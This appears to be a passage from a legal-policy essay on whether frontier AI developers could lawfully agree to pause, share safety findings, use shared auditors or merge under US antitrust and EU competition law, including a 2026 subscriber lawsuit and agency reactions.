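Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, outlaws contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, under which they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat some agreements as illegal per se (in themselves), whatever the companies' reasons for making them. The usual examples are agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output.

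If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to tell each other about ways of tricking their models into ignoring safeguards, a court would probably apply the rule of reason and find the agreement lawful. If the three instead agreed to train no larger models until next summer, the agreement would look much like one between oil producers to pump less. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that if a court saw a joint pause as an output restriction, it would find the pause illegal per se. The companies could not then defend it by arguing that it prevented a disaster.

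Felstead's 2025 paper describes two exceptions to the per se rule. Courts sometimes decline to apply the rule when they have little experience with a type of agreement, or when an industry couldn't offer its product at all without some agreement between competitors. The Supreme Court relied on the second exception in a 1984 case about college football, since teams have to agree on rules before they can play, but it still struck down the colleges' limits on televised games. AI developers could try the first exception, because courts have no experience with agreements to pause when a model fails a safety test. The second suits them less well, since they already sell models without agreements between competitors.

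The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring cases, and private plaintiffs can recover three times what they lost. If 20 million subscribers paid $20 a month and a six-month pause made their subscriptions worth 10 percent less, they would lose $240 million and could claim $720 million, which is not much for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Criminal charges, which only the Justice Department can bring, might worry executives more. Felstead also expects the prospect of years of litigation to deter companies even from agreements that a court might uphold.

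### From stopping alone to merging

The legal risk depends mainly on whether competitors have agreed on anything.

| Arrangement | Is there an agreement between competitors? | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|---|
| One developer stops alone | No | Little risk |
| Several stop in response to one another | No, unless a court infers one | Little risk if each decides for itself |
| Each signs a contract with a shared auditor | Arguably | Uncertain; the rule of reason might apply |
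| Developers sign a pausing agreement | Yes | High risk of being illegal per se |
| Developers form a joint research venture | Yes | Rule of reason for the research, but perhaps not for a promise to stop other work |
| A follower merges with the leader | Yes | Merger law applies, and near-equals would struggle to win approval |
| A law orders developers to stop | No | Lawful |

Several companies can stop one after another without breaking the law. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough to show a conspiracy, even if each company acts expecting the others to follow. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* behave this way when one stops because it sees that its rival has. Stopping together on a date known in advance takes less trust, but companies would usually have to talk first, and a court could infer an agreement from those talks.

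Public conditional pledges are harder to classify. When Anthropic says it expects to pause if others do, it is describing its own plans. If OpenAI and Google replied that they would do the same, and all three then paused, a plaintiff could call the exchange an offer and an acceptance.

In its stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a leading developer and to start assisting it. According to Felstead's 2025 paper, a promise only to stop competing could count as OpenAI's unilateral decision. But the leading developer would presumably have to consent to OpenAI's help, and OpenAI planned to settle the details in "case-by-case agreements". Carrying out the clause could therefore create an unlawful agreement to restrict output.

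The terms of such a deal could add to the risk. Near-equal followers want payment for leaving the race, but a leader that pays a rival to stay out of its market could be accused of dividing that market. They could face the same accusation if they agreed that one would serve businesses and the other consumers.

With a shared auditor, each developer signs its own contract and none signs with a rival. Felstead still sees a problem, because one company's failed test would stop another's work. An independent auditor with fixed, objective tests would improve the case for the rule of reason. The auditor might also count as a standards organisation, and Congress has guaranteed the rule of reason for such organisations when they develop standards. It would probably be even easier to defend a rule that each developer stops only when its own model reaches the threshold, since no company's result would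 affect another's output.

Joint research ventures have similar protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Partners that notify the government also limit any damages to what the plaintiffs actually lost. Felstead thinks the act would cover much joint safety testing. But it excludes agreements that restrict what the partners supply, so it might not protect a promise by members of an AI consortium to shut down their competing projects.

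A merger with the leader falls under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bars mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Regulators measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. A market split equally among three companies scores 3,333, and a merger between two of them would raise the score by more than 2,200 points, to 5,556. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the Justice Department and the FTC presume harm when a merger raises the score by more than 100 points to above 1,800.

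Section 7 also covers purchases of shares. Developers that owned a quarter of one another would race less hard because each would profit if a rival won. Regulators would object to the share purchases because they weaken competition in this way.

### Credible terms are also evidence

A mutual pledge is more believable if each developer has to report a failed test, let others verify that it has stopped, and pay a penalty for cheating. Felstead points out that the same terms would establish that the competitors had an agreement and what it required. A joint document that takes effect when the last developer signs protects developers from committing alone, but it would be about the clearest evidence of an agreement a plaintiff could have.

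Courts also generally won't enforce a contract to do something illegal, so a developer that broke a pausing agreement could refuse to pay the penalty by arguing that the agreement was unlawful from the start.

The conflict is worst among near-equal developers, because a pause does little unless they all join, but an agreement that includes every leading company also does the most harm to competition.

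On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay calling for slower progress, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of paying users across the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies made an illegal deal when the leaders of the other three companies publicly endorsed the essay, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite the July petition by AI employees as an earlier sign of coordination. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

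The leaders' statements were too vague to be good pledges, but that vagueness may be the companies' best defence in court. Under *Twombly*, the subscribers must allege facts that suggest an agreement, and four executives expressing similar opinions may not be enough.

Competitors can break competition law by exchanging sensitive information, such as planned release dates, even without a formal agreement to restrict output. A shared auditor could reduce this risk by reporting only whether each developer had kept to the agreed limit, but the developers would still need a legal defence for the limit itself.

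### Can safety justify the agreement?

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition benefits the public, so an industry couldn't defend itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous.

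Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different in kind, because a disaster could be catastrophic and would mostly hurt people who had no part in any transaction. Customers can choose a safer product for themselves, but they can't protect other people from what another customer buys. However, a badly designed bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the Court still rejected the defence. The stronger distinction is the possible scale of an AI disaster, which judges may feel poorly equipped to estimate.

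Some antitrust experts don't want agencies to weigh safety against lost competition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned a panel of unnamed experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and one argued that agencies lack the expertise to do this. Accepting safety as an excuse could also lead companies to ask for exceptions for other social goals.

Developers might do better to argue that their agreement helps competition, which counts as a benefit under the rule of reason. For example, more customers might buy AI systems if every developer had to pass the same safety test. This argument works better for a shared standard than for a pause, during which customers get no new models.

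### What came of the agencies' inquiry

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. On February 23, 2026, they opened a joint inquiry into possible replacements, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury reported that the agencies had extended the comment deadline to May 21. Felstead says several submissions asked the agencies to protect safety cooperation between AI laboratories.

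As of July 1, the agencies were still working on the update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In November, many of the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety cooperation, so the inquiry doesn't seem to have settled what developers may do.

Officials have reacted coolly to requests for antitrust exemptions. Amodei's September essay asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption to begin. Three days after the essay, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, because the regulations would protect them from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

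The administration described a bid for a broad exemption as digging a moat against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. A senior US official was more open, saying enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

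### Guidance, a safe harbour or a legal duty

New guidelines could explain when a pause would qualify for the rule of reason. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on whether it intends to challenge a particular plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Most of the Chamber's experts opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance, and one noted that agencies can easily update it. But neither guidance nor a letter would bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so the subscribers could have sued in September even if the companies had held a favourable letter.

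Some lawyers think existing law already lets the companies cooperate enough on safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that it allows more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is probably right for testing and sharing information, but an agreement to pause is a much harder case.

Congress could create a safe harbour that protects cooperation under set conditions. Felstead's 2025 paper suggests amending the law on joint research to cover pauses that respond to a specific risk, have a time limit and are open to review. Another model is the exemption Congress created in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for exchanging "information or assistance" to reduce the risks of frontier models. It would cover notice of a failed test and perhaps the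 help OpenAI promised in its Charter, but it is unclear whether it would cover the promise to stop competing.

A law that required developers to stop at a given threshold would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. In June Felstead called legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Amodei's November outline and the bills before Congress have since made it more likely. Even the subscribers suing the companies accept that the companies are allowed to ask for regulation.

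### EU law and directors' duties

The EU's main rule on agreements between competitors, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, expressly prohibits those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which describes a joint pause fairly well. An agreement can escape the ban if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Developers could argue that making AI safer is progress, but they would have trouble meeting the last condition if every leading company paused.

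The EU's antitrust chief says competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their risks, so companies don't need an agreement with one another to adopt those measures.

A pledge that satisfies competition law could still lead to a dispute with the developer's shareholders. *Two Anthropics* explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public benefit alongside shareholder returns. That duty helps them defend an expensive pause but doesn't require one. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation, but its directors could defend a short pause as protection against a disaster that would ruin the company. American courts rarely overrule a business decision that directors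 made carefully and in good faith.

Directors would find it much harder to justify giving up an even chance of winning and getting nothing in return. Payment from the leader would help them defend the decision to shareholders, but it would make the deal look more like an illegal division of the market. They would breach their duties to the company by approving a deal they knew was illegal, even if it was profitable.
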